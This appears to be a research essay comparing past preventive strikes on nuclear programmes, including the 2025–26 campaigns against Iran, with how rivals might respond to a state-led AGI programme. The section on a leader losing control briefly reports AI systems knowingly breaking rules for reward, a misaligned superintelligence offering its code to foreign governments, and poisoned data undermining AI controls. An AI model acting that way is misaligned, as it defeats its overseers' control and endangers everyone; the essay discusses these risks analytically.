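In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause what he later called "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September, before it began operating. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there. Few foreign leaders complained.

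### Iran, June 2025 to December 2026

Iran's enemies first tried covert methods. Stuxnet disabled about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and its output soon recovered. Assassins, whom most observers link to Israel, killed at least five people connected with the programme between 2010 and 2020. These operations carried less risk of war than bombing, but Iran's knowledge and equipment continued to grow. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which takes little further work to raise to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

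Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within twelve days they had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, although the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

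Officials immediately disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. A leaked US Defense Intelligence Agency report put the delay at "maybe a few months". President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* contrasts the optimistic Israeli view with that of the arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

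| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | Delay to the programme | "Maybe a few months" |
| Other US officials | Delay to the programme | About two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence | Time to rebuild the three sites | "Years" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Delay to Iran's ability to build weapons | "Many years" |
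| Acton and Lewis | Time to build a weapon | About a year |

Gabbard and Acton could both be right, because they were answering different questions. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz and Fordow but much less time to make one bomb, because it could use a small hidden plant and uranium it had already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Israeli commission disagreed more seriously, and both had reasons to lean the way they did. Israel wanted to show that its campaign had succeeded, while the agency was making a first guess within days of the strikes.

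The most useful figures come from a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco. According to their sources, US intelligence agencies believed before the June strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards put the time at nine months to a year. The implied delay is three to nine months, from a campaign that involved two of the world's most capable air forces. These estimates assume Iran decides to build a bomb, and there is no verified evidence that it has decided to.

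The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. American strikes concentrated on Iran's leadership, armed forces and defence industry, though Israel hit several nuclear sites. After two months of war, American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon had not changed. The most important remaining targets were probably underground, beyond the reach of American bombs. US officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to take the enriched uranium.

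Killing scientists may have caused a longer delay than these estimates allow. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security concluded the 2026 strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn enriched uranium into a working weapon. David Albright, who runs the institute, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". His claim is plausible, since a first bomb depends on people who have done the delicate parts of the work before. But outsiders can hardly measure how much know-how was lost, and they may not know whom those people have trained.

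Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gives the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms are buried at Isfahan and perhaps 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

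Before the attacks, inspectors could visit every site that Iran had declared. They have since been to the Bushehr power station, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites, and in November it said they would have to wait until the war had permanently ended. Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The complaint is self-serving, but showing inspectors what survived may indeed give Iran's enemies a list of targets, even though refusing gives them more reason to suspect that it is building a bomb.

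Bombing does not seem to have made Iran more willing to give up its uranium. In June 2026 Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute the material and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). American strikes had resumed by July, when US intelligence analysts judged them unlikely to soften Iran's position, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the situation in early December, when talks were stalled, the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. The case fits Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection to the standard theory of preventive war well, because the attackers delayed Iran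 without disarming it and were fighting it again within nine months.

### Who was protecting a monopoly

Israel's nuclear monopoly in the Middle East accounts for most of the attacks since 1981, but several of the earlier attackers had no nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Connection to a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Allied raids on Vemork, 1942–44 | No | Tried to prevent a German monopoly |
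| United States on Oranienburg, 1945 | Not yet | Protected the coming American monopoly |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | No | Tried to prevent an Iraqi monopoly over Iran |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Protected Israel's regional monopoly |
| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–88 | No | Slight, since Iraq was mainly attacking the economy |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes | Helped to preserve Israel's monopoly, though they had other aims |
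| Iraq on Dimona, 1991 | No | Struck at the monopoly holder during a war |
| Israel on al Kibar, 2007 | Yes | Protected Israel's regional monopoly |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025–26 | Yes | Protected Israel's regional monopoly |

Only the attacks on Vemork, Osirak in 1980 and Dimona came from challengers or from states that feared becoming challengers. In each case the attacker was already at war with the country whose programme it hit. Fuhrmann's survey contains no case of a challenger starting a war by bombing a rival's nuclear plant.

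Egypt is the challenger that came closest to attacking a rival just before the rival got the bomb, which is the situation people worry about with AGI. In May 1967 it had plans to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona, possibly with Soviet help, though historians dispute this. Egyptian aircraft flew over the area twice that month. President Nasser seems to have called off an air offensive planned for 27 May, which would have included Dimona, after warnings from Washington and Moscow. The flights had made Israeli leaders fear for the reactor, and on 5 June Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force.

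India had already tested a nuclear device, in 1974, and Pakistan had not when India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi looked into a joint attack with Israel in 1982 and again in 1984, and at one point approved a raid but called it off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv revived the idea in 1986 and 1987. Indian officials worried that other countries would condemn them, and Pakistan could have retaliated against India's own nuclear plants, which Pakistani officials considered doing in 1984. In December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since the agreement took effect. The agreement has lasted even though they are still enemies and both now have nuclear weapons.

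In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. It asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, where South Africa enriched uranium, but Washington declined. South Africa went on to build six bombs and gave them up around 1990. South Africa was distant and no direct threat to the Soviet Union, so this was not a case of a state protecting its nuclear monopoly against a rival.

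South Korea thought about raiding North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon as early as 1991. The United States made plans to attack North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994, when the North was obstructing inspections. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. A deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production made an attack unnecessary for the time being, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

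Governments planning an attack often looked for a partner and were usually refused. Khrushchev turned Kennedy down over China, and Iran turned Israel down in 1977. The United States refused to join the Soviet Union against South Africa's programme or Israel against Syria's. A partner can supply bases or aircraft and share the blame, but it must risk war over a threat that may matter much less to it. In June 2025 Israel had no bombs that could reach Fordow's deepest halls, and Trump made the unusual decision to join its campaign.

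### Did the strikes work?

The attack on Syria is the clearest success. Syria had one reactor, which had not yet started, and depended on North Korea for the design. There is no sign that Syria tried again, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have made another attempt very difficult. If the reactor had survived, the government would have lost control of it in 2014, when Islamic State captured the area.

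Fuhrmann attributes much of the success of the attacks on Iraq and Syria to the small number of targets. Both countries had a single plant that mattered more than all the others, and neither was about to build a weapon. Iran had two enrichment sites, a uranium conversion centre, a heavy-water plant and two reactors when he wrote. He judged that an attack on Iran was much less likely to succeed, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have mostly supported his judgement. They did enormous damage to the known plants, but Iran still had its most valuable material and probably some sites that the attackers had missed or could not reach. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the damage as "in many cases, catastrophic", but it also lists two important sites that nobody attacked in June 2025, including a tunnel complex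 near Natanz called Pickaxe Mountain.

Timing matters as well as the number of targets. A reactor that has never run contains no plutonium, so destroying it leaves the country no material to hide. A country that already has enriched uranium can move it elsewhere, and the attacker may never find out whether it did. An attacker would have faced the same problem with China's plants in 1964.

### The argument over Osirak

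The 1981 raid is harder to judge. It destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. Many Israelis and Americans came to see it as the model of an effective attack that needed few resources, especially after 1991, when the United States fought Iraq without having to worry about an Iraqi bomb.

Critics argue that the raid increased the danger. Before it, they say, Iraq had a safeguarded reactor and some scientists interested in weapons, but no organised effort to build a bomb. Making plutonium at Osirak in secret would have been difficult with IAEA inspectors visiting and French technicians working there. A few months after the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium. The most careful version of this case is Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She concludes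 that the attack set off a covert weapons programme, and that ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, claimed that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. Many accounts of Osirak repeat these figures, but Hamza exaggerated his own importance, and his claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were unreliable. Inspectors in the 1990s independently confirmed that the secret programme was very large.

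Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records (*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, 2011) that he had hoped since the late 1970s that nuclear weapons would deter Israel from using its own while Arab armies fought a conventional war. If so, he might have started the secret programme without any Israeli attack, perhaps because of the war with Iran, and he would have had Osirak too. Defenders can also point out that enrichment was a slower and harder route than a ready-made French reactor. Braut-Hegghammer accepts this, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began.

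Both sides are partly right. The sudden increase in money and staff, and Jafar's release, strongly suggest that the raid affected Saddam's priorities. But he had wanted a bomb before the raid, and although he had no organisation to build one in 1981, he could have set one up later anyway. The raid probably brought a serious weapons programme forward while closing off the route that Iraq had been preparing. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on how soon Saddam would have tried to use the reactor, which nobody knows. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 then led to the war and inspections that ended the programme. If Iraq had not made that mistake, people might now blame the raid for prompting it to build a bomb.

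The firmest lesson of the Iraqi case seems to be that an attack can turn an open programme into a hidden one. Israel's attack removed the part of the Iraqi programme that foreigners could watch. The same has happened in Iran, where the IAEA knew far more about the uranium on 12 June 2025 than it has since.

### What the statistics show

Around thirty countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, but only four had their programmes attacked by another state's armed forces before they had a bomb. To find out what made those four different, researchers have to compare them with the programmes that nobody attacked, which are easy to forget when reading case studies.

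Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, were the first to do this with a large dataset. They collected every instance they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, provided that the target had no nuclear weapons. They then tested which features of the two states made an attack or serious planning more likely, compared with the far more common situation in which nothing happened. Three features mattered:

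- a history of violent conflict between the two states
- a highly autocratic government in the state with the nuclear programme
- foreign policy interests that were far apart

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violence was strongly associated with a higher chance of an attack or of serious planning for one. They estimated a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past violence made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would turn up only about once in 200 tries.

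The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the figure comes from a logit model, the usual choice for rare yes-or-no events, each extra unit on the scale of past violence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to more than 120. At the central estimate, a pair of states with a 0.1% chance of an attack in a given year would then have a chance of about 1.7%, which is a big increase but still leaves an attack very unlikely.

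In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same numbers. This rules out a slip in the calculation but does not test whether the original study used the right cases or model.

Every country without nuclear weapons whose programme another state attacked was a dictatorship or, like Norway, under the control of one, although democracies such as Australia, France and India also built bombs or considered it. Fuhrmann's explanation is that parliaments and courts restrain democratic leaders, so their neighbours are less afraid of them having a bomb. But many of the democracies were also allies of the United States, the state best able to attack them. Democracies without that protection were not entirely safe, since Egypt planned to bomb Israel's reactor and Pakistan considered attacking India's plants. Conflict may explain as much as the form of government. Israel left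 Algeria's nuclear programme alone even though Algeria was a hostile dictatorship, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the absence of a major war between them.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported, more surprisingly, that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and neither, apparently, did fear of international condemnation. This is hard to reconcile with the archives. American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea largely because of what might follow, and Indian officials said that they had worried about condemnation. One likely reason is that the dataset includes serious consideration of an attack as well as actual strikes, so a government that planned a raid and then decided it was too dangerous counts as a positive case. The result is therefore stronger evidence that fear of retaliation does not stop governments from planning attacks than that it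 does not stop them from attacking.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme, mainly where the attacker had completely destroyed an essential plant. They doubted that an attack on Iran would meet those conditions. Doreen Horschig has since compiled a dataset covering 1942 to 2023, a period that includes Israel's raid on Syria but ends before the campaigns against Iran, by far the biggest attacks on any nuclear programme.

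### Why the numbers can carry only so much

There are very few cases, and they are not independent. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was the target in 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998. The Iranian and Israeli attacks on Osirak were less than nine months apart and aimed at the same reactor, and the strikes of the 1990s all grew out of one war. A statistical model can treat these as separate events, but they provide much less evidence than the same number of attacks on unrelated countries would.

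States also tend to attack where they expect to succeed and where the victim can do little to retaliate, so the record probably makes attacks look more effective and less harmful to the attacker than they would be against an average nuclear programme. Other countries may have given up the idea of a bomb because they expected an attack, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts. These countries appear in the data as places where nothing happened, even though the threat of force worked.

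The data on attacks that governments only considered may also reflect which archives are open as much as which governments considered attacking. Researchers know a great deal about what Kennedy's advisers discussed because the United States has opened so many of its files. They know much less about Soviet, Chinese or Iraqi discussions, and some accounts of the plans against Kahuta and the Y Plant rest on a few interviews. Air strikes are much easier to count than secret plans, or than sabotage that the victim may never have noticed or admitted.

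The most serious limit of this evidence for thinking about AGI is that almost all the attacks were on countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps deliberately excluded targets that had them, but including those targets would have added almost no cases. Governments considered attacking the Soviet Union and China after those countries had the bomb, but never did. Only Iraq attacked the nuclear centre of a state that already had the bomb. It fired a handful of inaccurate missiles in 1991, while a coalition of some of the world's strongest armies was already bombing Baghdad.

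## How far the nuclear comparison holds for AGI

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build AGI, can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike almost every country whose nuclear programme another state has attacked. Other differences between AGI and the bomb would also change how a rival responds, some making an attack less likely and others making it more tempting.

### The argument over the analogy

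Writers have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. She finds it useful as a warning against giving individuals enormous power, but her main argument is that it is misdirecting policy. The historian Adam Tooze is more hostile in *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's Manhattan Project*, a 2026 column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, objecting that invoking Los Alamos creates drama and urgency but also reassures people, and so sanitises the danger. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to serve as a basis for policy.

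The analogy also has defenders. Chakravorti (2026) prefers it to the usual comparisons with electrification, because AI and nuclear technology both involve systemic risks, early brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the analogy and gives it a qualified defence. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, calls it imperfect but argues that strategists should keep reading Cold War theory because there is no equally rich body of work about AI.

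Much of this argument is about regulation, such as whether AI needs its own version of the IAEA. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework. The analogy could be a poor guide to regulation and still help predict what a rival would do, though only some of its features matter for that prediction.

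| Feature | Nuclear weapons, 1945–64 | AGI | Likely effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants, which spies often missed | Visible data centres, hidden capabilities | More espionage and more mistakes |
| Sites and suppliers | Uranium proved plentiful | Few chip suppliers, many data centres | More denial, less decisive strikes |
| Copying | Stolen designs still needed factories | Stolen weights need only chips | More theft, less need to attack |
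| Speed | Arsenals grew over years | Disputed | A faster shift makes attack more tempting |
| First success | A detectable explosion | Probably no clear moment | No obvious deadline for an attack |
| Civilian use | Small at first | Very large | Counter-programmes almost certain |
| Loss of control | No close equivalent | A serious risk | Motives for both sabotage and restraint |
| Rival's deterrent | None in 1945 | Already exists | Attack much less likely while it lasts |

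### What a rival can see

A rival can count data centres by satellite but cannot tell what the models inside them can do. Rendall and colleagues note that even experts' measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems. Public releases are also a poor guide, because a company or government can withhold its best models.

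A sensible government would respond by spying more and starting its own programme before it had proof that it needed one. It might also attack because of a false belief. In a RAND volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this long period of ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's proposal depends on rivals staying open while they race, and the Soviet and American programmes give little reason to expect that.

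A nuclear test at least showed other states when a rival had the bomb. The Modern War Institute doubts that there will be any equivalent for AI of the air filters that detected the Soviet test in 1949. Neither side is likely to know when the other has reached superintelligence, or when its AI has begun to improve itself. Even in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence until they saw more.

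The lack of a clear moment affects a challenger in two ways. First, Stalin had good intelligence for years but started his crash programme only after Hiroshima, so a challenger that never gets such a shock might react late. Second, the challenger has no obvious deadline for an attack. Israel knew it had to bomb the Syrian reactor before it started running, but a government watching an AGI programme could keep deciding that there was still time, or could panic over a false alarm. This probably favours sabotage over open attack, since a government can justify a limited, deniable operation on much weaker evidence than a war.

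### Chips, data centres and stolen weights

Groves could not keep uranium from the Soviet Union because uranium turned out to be common. Advanced chips are much harder to find elsewhere, since a large share come from Taiwan, so denying them to a rival should work for longer than denying uranium did in the 1940s. But the United States got much of its wartime uranium from the Belgian Congo, far from any rival, whereas China claims Taiwan as its own territory. If Taiwan's chip factories stopped working, a challenger that export controls had already cut off from the best chips would lose less than the leader. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

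Data centres are less concentrated than chip factories. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million specialised AI processors. A training run may depend on a few sites, but a government could move the work to others and store copies of a finished model almost anywhere. The raids on Iraq and Syria worked best where one plant mattered more than all the rest. An attack on American data centres would resemble the campaign against Iran more than those raids, but with far more targets and a much stronger opponent.

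AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Fuchs's information saved Soviet scientists a year or two, but they still had to build the reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Theft is therefore a better substitute for a counter-programme than it was in the 1940s. It also weakens the case for attacking the leader, who may not stay ahead for long. But theft may help less if AI is speeding up the leader's research, because a stolen model would soon be out of date. A challenger short of chips could also run far fewer copies of the model than the leader could.

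One objection to the nuclear comparison is that companies sometimes release their AI models publicly. A *Foreign Affairs* essay on the "nuclear-AI analogy", which Gibbons quotes, argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly contrasts nuclear assets, which are easy to notice, with openly released models, which spread beyond anyone's control. A challenger loses less by being behind if it can download a model nearly as good as the leader's. But a state-led AGI programme would presumably keep its best models secret, so this objection applies better to today's industry than to such a programme.

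### How fast power could shift

In Powell's theory, the speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. American nuclear power grew slowly, but AGI might change the balance much faster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

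Pruet and colleagues consider what that could mean for submarines, which protect a nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, navies would have a century of progress by 2040. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but the science would already be fifty years beyond what its designers expected by the end of its service life.

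Sceptics reply that ideas still have to be put into practice. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on "the assimilation process".

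Part of this scepticism is out of date. In a 2025 essay, Fearon gave chess, image recognition and protein folding as typical of the well-defined, fairly narrow problems that AI could solve. Pruet and colleagues report that by February 2026 a single model could write software, solve some kinds of advanced mathematical problems and reason strategically, and that AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. The Modern War Institute also considered it uncertain whether models would keep improving with more computing power. Pruet and colleagues report that models have so far improved steadily, while the computing used to train the largest ones has grown more than ten-billion-fold since 2010.

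The sceptics' point about adoption has held up better. AI has advanced fastest on problems with clear right answers, as in mathematics and science, which can be solved without factories. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that fitting AI into useful work still takes great effort. If this pattern continues, research will speed up well before armies and factories do. A challenger would then learn of alarming research advances while it still had time to build or steal something comparable, which makes a desperate attack less likely. It would have much less time if AI also learned to design and run factories.

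### A commercial technology

Tooze finds it unprecedented that a technology as geopolitically important as AI came from the private sector, out of the same technical and commercial logic as search engines and online advertising. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI paper, concludes that governments will get access to powerful AI but will not control its timing or priorities.

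Any large economy has commercial reasons to develop advanced AI, whatever its rivals do, whereas few countries would have built uranium enrichment plants in the 1940s without a military reason. This makes counter-programmes almost certain. Commercial use also makes open attack politically riskier, since bombing a large data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on it.

Rival states would find it harder to bargain over AI than over nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and distinctive infrastructure, while military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Inspectors could check a promise about military AI only by looking deep into a country's economy and armed forces, so a challenger would struggle to trust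 it.

A state-led programme would remove some of these differences. The government would decide the timing, and it could move researchers to guarded sites, in conditions closer to the "monastic, state-imposed isolation" that the Modern War Institute ascribes to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. Isolation would make theft harder, though Los Alamos still had Soviet spies. The change of policy would also be conspicuous, and rivals that had tolerated a commercial race might see it as preparation for something worse.

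### A leader that loses control

Nuclear planners worried about accidents and unauthorised launches, but even an imaginary doomsday machine was a simple device with no goals of its own. An AGI might have goals that its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

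A rival would therefore have to fear the leader's failure as well as its success. This could justify sabotage even for a government that did not expect the leader to threaten it. But sabotage might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The Modern War Institute warns that false signals or poisoned data could damage the features that keep an AI under control. It suggests that nuclear powers may eventually rule out some kinds of tampering with AI linked to nuclear forces. Theft is also risky, because a stolen model could be just as hard to control. Rendall and colleagues mention that a misaligned superintelligence might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

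The same danger gives both sides a reason to slow down. The Lowy Institute doubts they will, and describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know AGI is unsafe but each fears the other's AGI more. In that account, the winner gains nearly everything and the loser forfeits its sovereignty. But a loser with nuclear weapons might keep its sovereignty.

### Rivals that can already retaliate

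In 1945 the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack only by invading western Europe. China today has nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Its arsenal is much smaller than America's but could still destroy a number of American cities.

This difference is the basis of Fearon's essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of the population of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that even if AGI made one country enormously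 rich, that country still could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more. This protects a challenger from coercion, and should also discourage it from bombing the leader's data centres. But a crisis over AGI is still possible, because a government that thought its survival was at stake might accept a very high risk of nuclear war, and its opponent might not realise this in time.

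Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, agree that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of an AGI race will not rule the world. They add that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and if America lost the race, it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country with AGI might therefore start and win more conventional wars, as long as it did not invade another nuclear power.

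Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize disputed territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He expects better surveillance and targeting to favour the defender in most cases, because attacking troops must cross open ground. Even so, a country with allies or territorial disputes has a great deal to lose if a rival gets AGI first. A secure deterrent weakens that country's motive for a preventive attack much more than its motive for a counter-programme.

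### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

All of this assumes that the deterrent keeps working. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib observe that, if he is right, the first country to build such AI would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex any territory it wanted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes a less exotic way that deterrence could fail. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than a rival could build countermeasures.

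Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a country has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 100 only 37% of the time. Raising the chance to 99.9% per launcher would raise the success rate to about 90%, but a one-in-ten risk of losing a city or more is still enormous. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detecting submarines might expose a whole fleet, and a single fault in the attacker's software could save it. The attacker could not rehearse the operation to find out whether it would work.

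The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air or putting missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow. If missile defences became very good, the defender could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the hiding side as much as the searching side, for example with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive and are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, and that churning seawater limits how far a submarine's sound carries.

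Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He suggests protecting the orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An AI that was very good at mathematics might find weaknesses in the encryption, but it could not work out the printed codes, because random codes used only once contain no pattern.

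Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to their weapons than gorillas are at guessing how humans might defeat them. A threat that is hard to imagine can still be likely. Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary, and racing to build it first would make little sense. He therefore prefers to start from what AGI probably could not do. The uncertainty that Rendall and colleagues stress also gives an attacker less reason for confidence, since the attack would rely on abilities that nobody could verify, and deterrence requires only enough doubt to make an attack look reckless.

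Fearon's case is weakest on timing. Most of his countermeasures already exist or would be quick to adopt, but new submarines take many years to build. If AI sped up manufacturing as much as the Foundation for American Innovation expects, a rival with a small arsenal and less AI could fall behind before it had adapted. China is more exposed to this than Russia or the United States. It is still hard to see how the leading state could be sure enough of success to attack in peacetime. Smaller improvements seem more likely, and Fearon thinks they would mainly increase arms racing and fear of a first strike during a crisis.

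A challenger that already has nuclear weapons can respond in a way Stalin could not, by strengthening its nuclear forces instead of trying to catch up in AI. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Goldstein and Salib list more frightening possibilities. Governments might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each of these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, even if the AGI that prompted it could never have disarmed a rival.

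A government would be most tempted to attack the leading state's AGI programme if it trusted its own nuclear deterrent today but expected to lose it within a year or two. Until then, it could bomb data centres and still threaten nuclear retaliation if the leading state hit back.

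## Would a rival attack a state-led AGI programme? Analysts' arguments and war games

A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack, but it would also have to notice the danger in time, have a way to stop the leading state, and accept the risk of war. Analysts disagree about how likely all of this is.

### The argument that a rival would attack

The best-known argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Rivals would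 therefore threaten to disable the project, by anything from covert interference to physical attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already approaching a standoff in which none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

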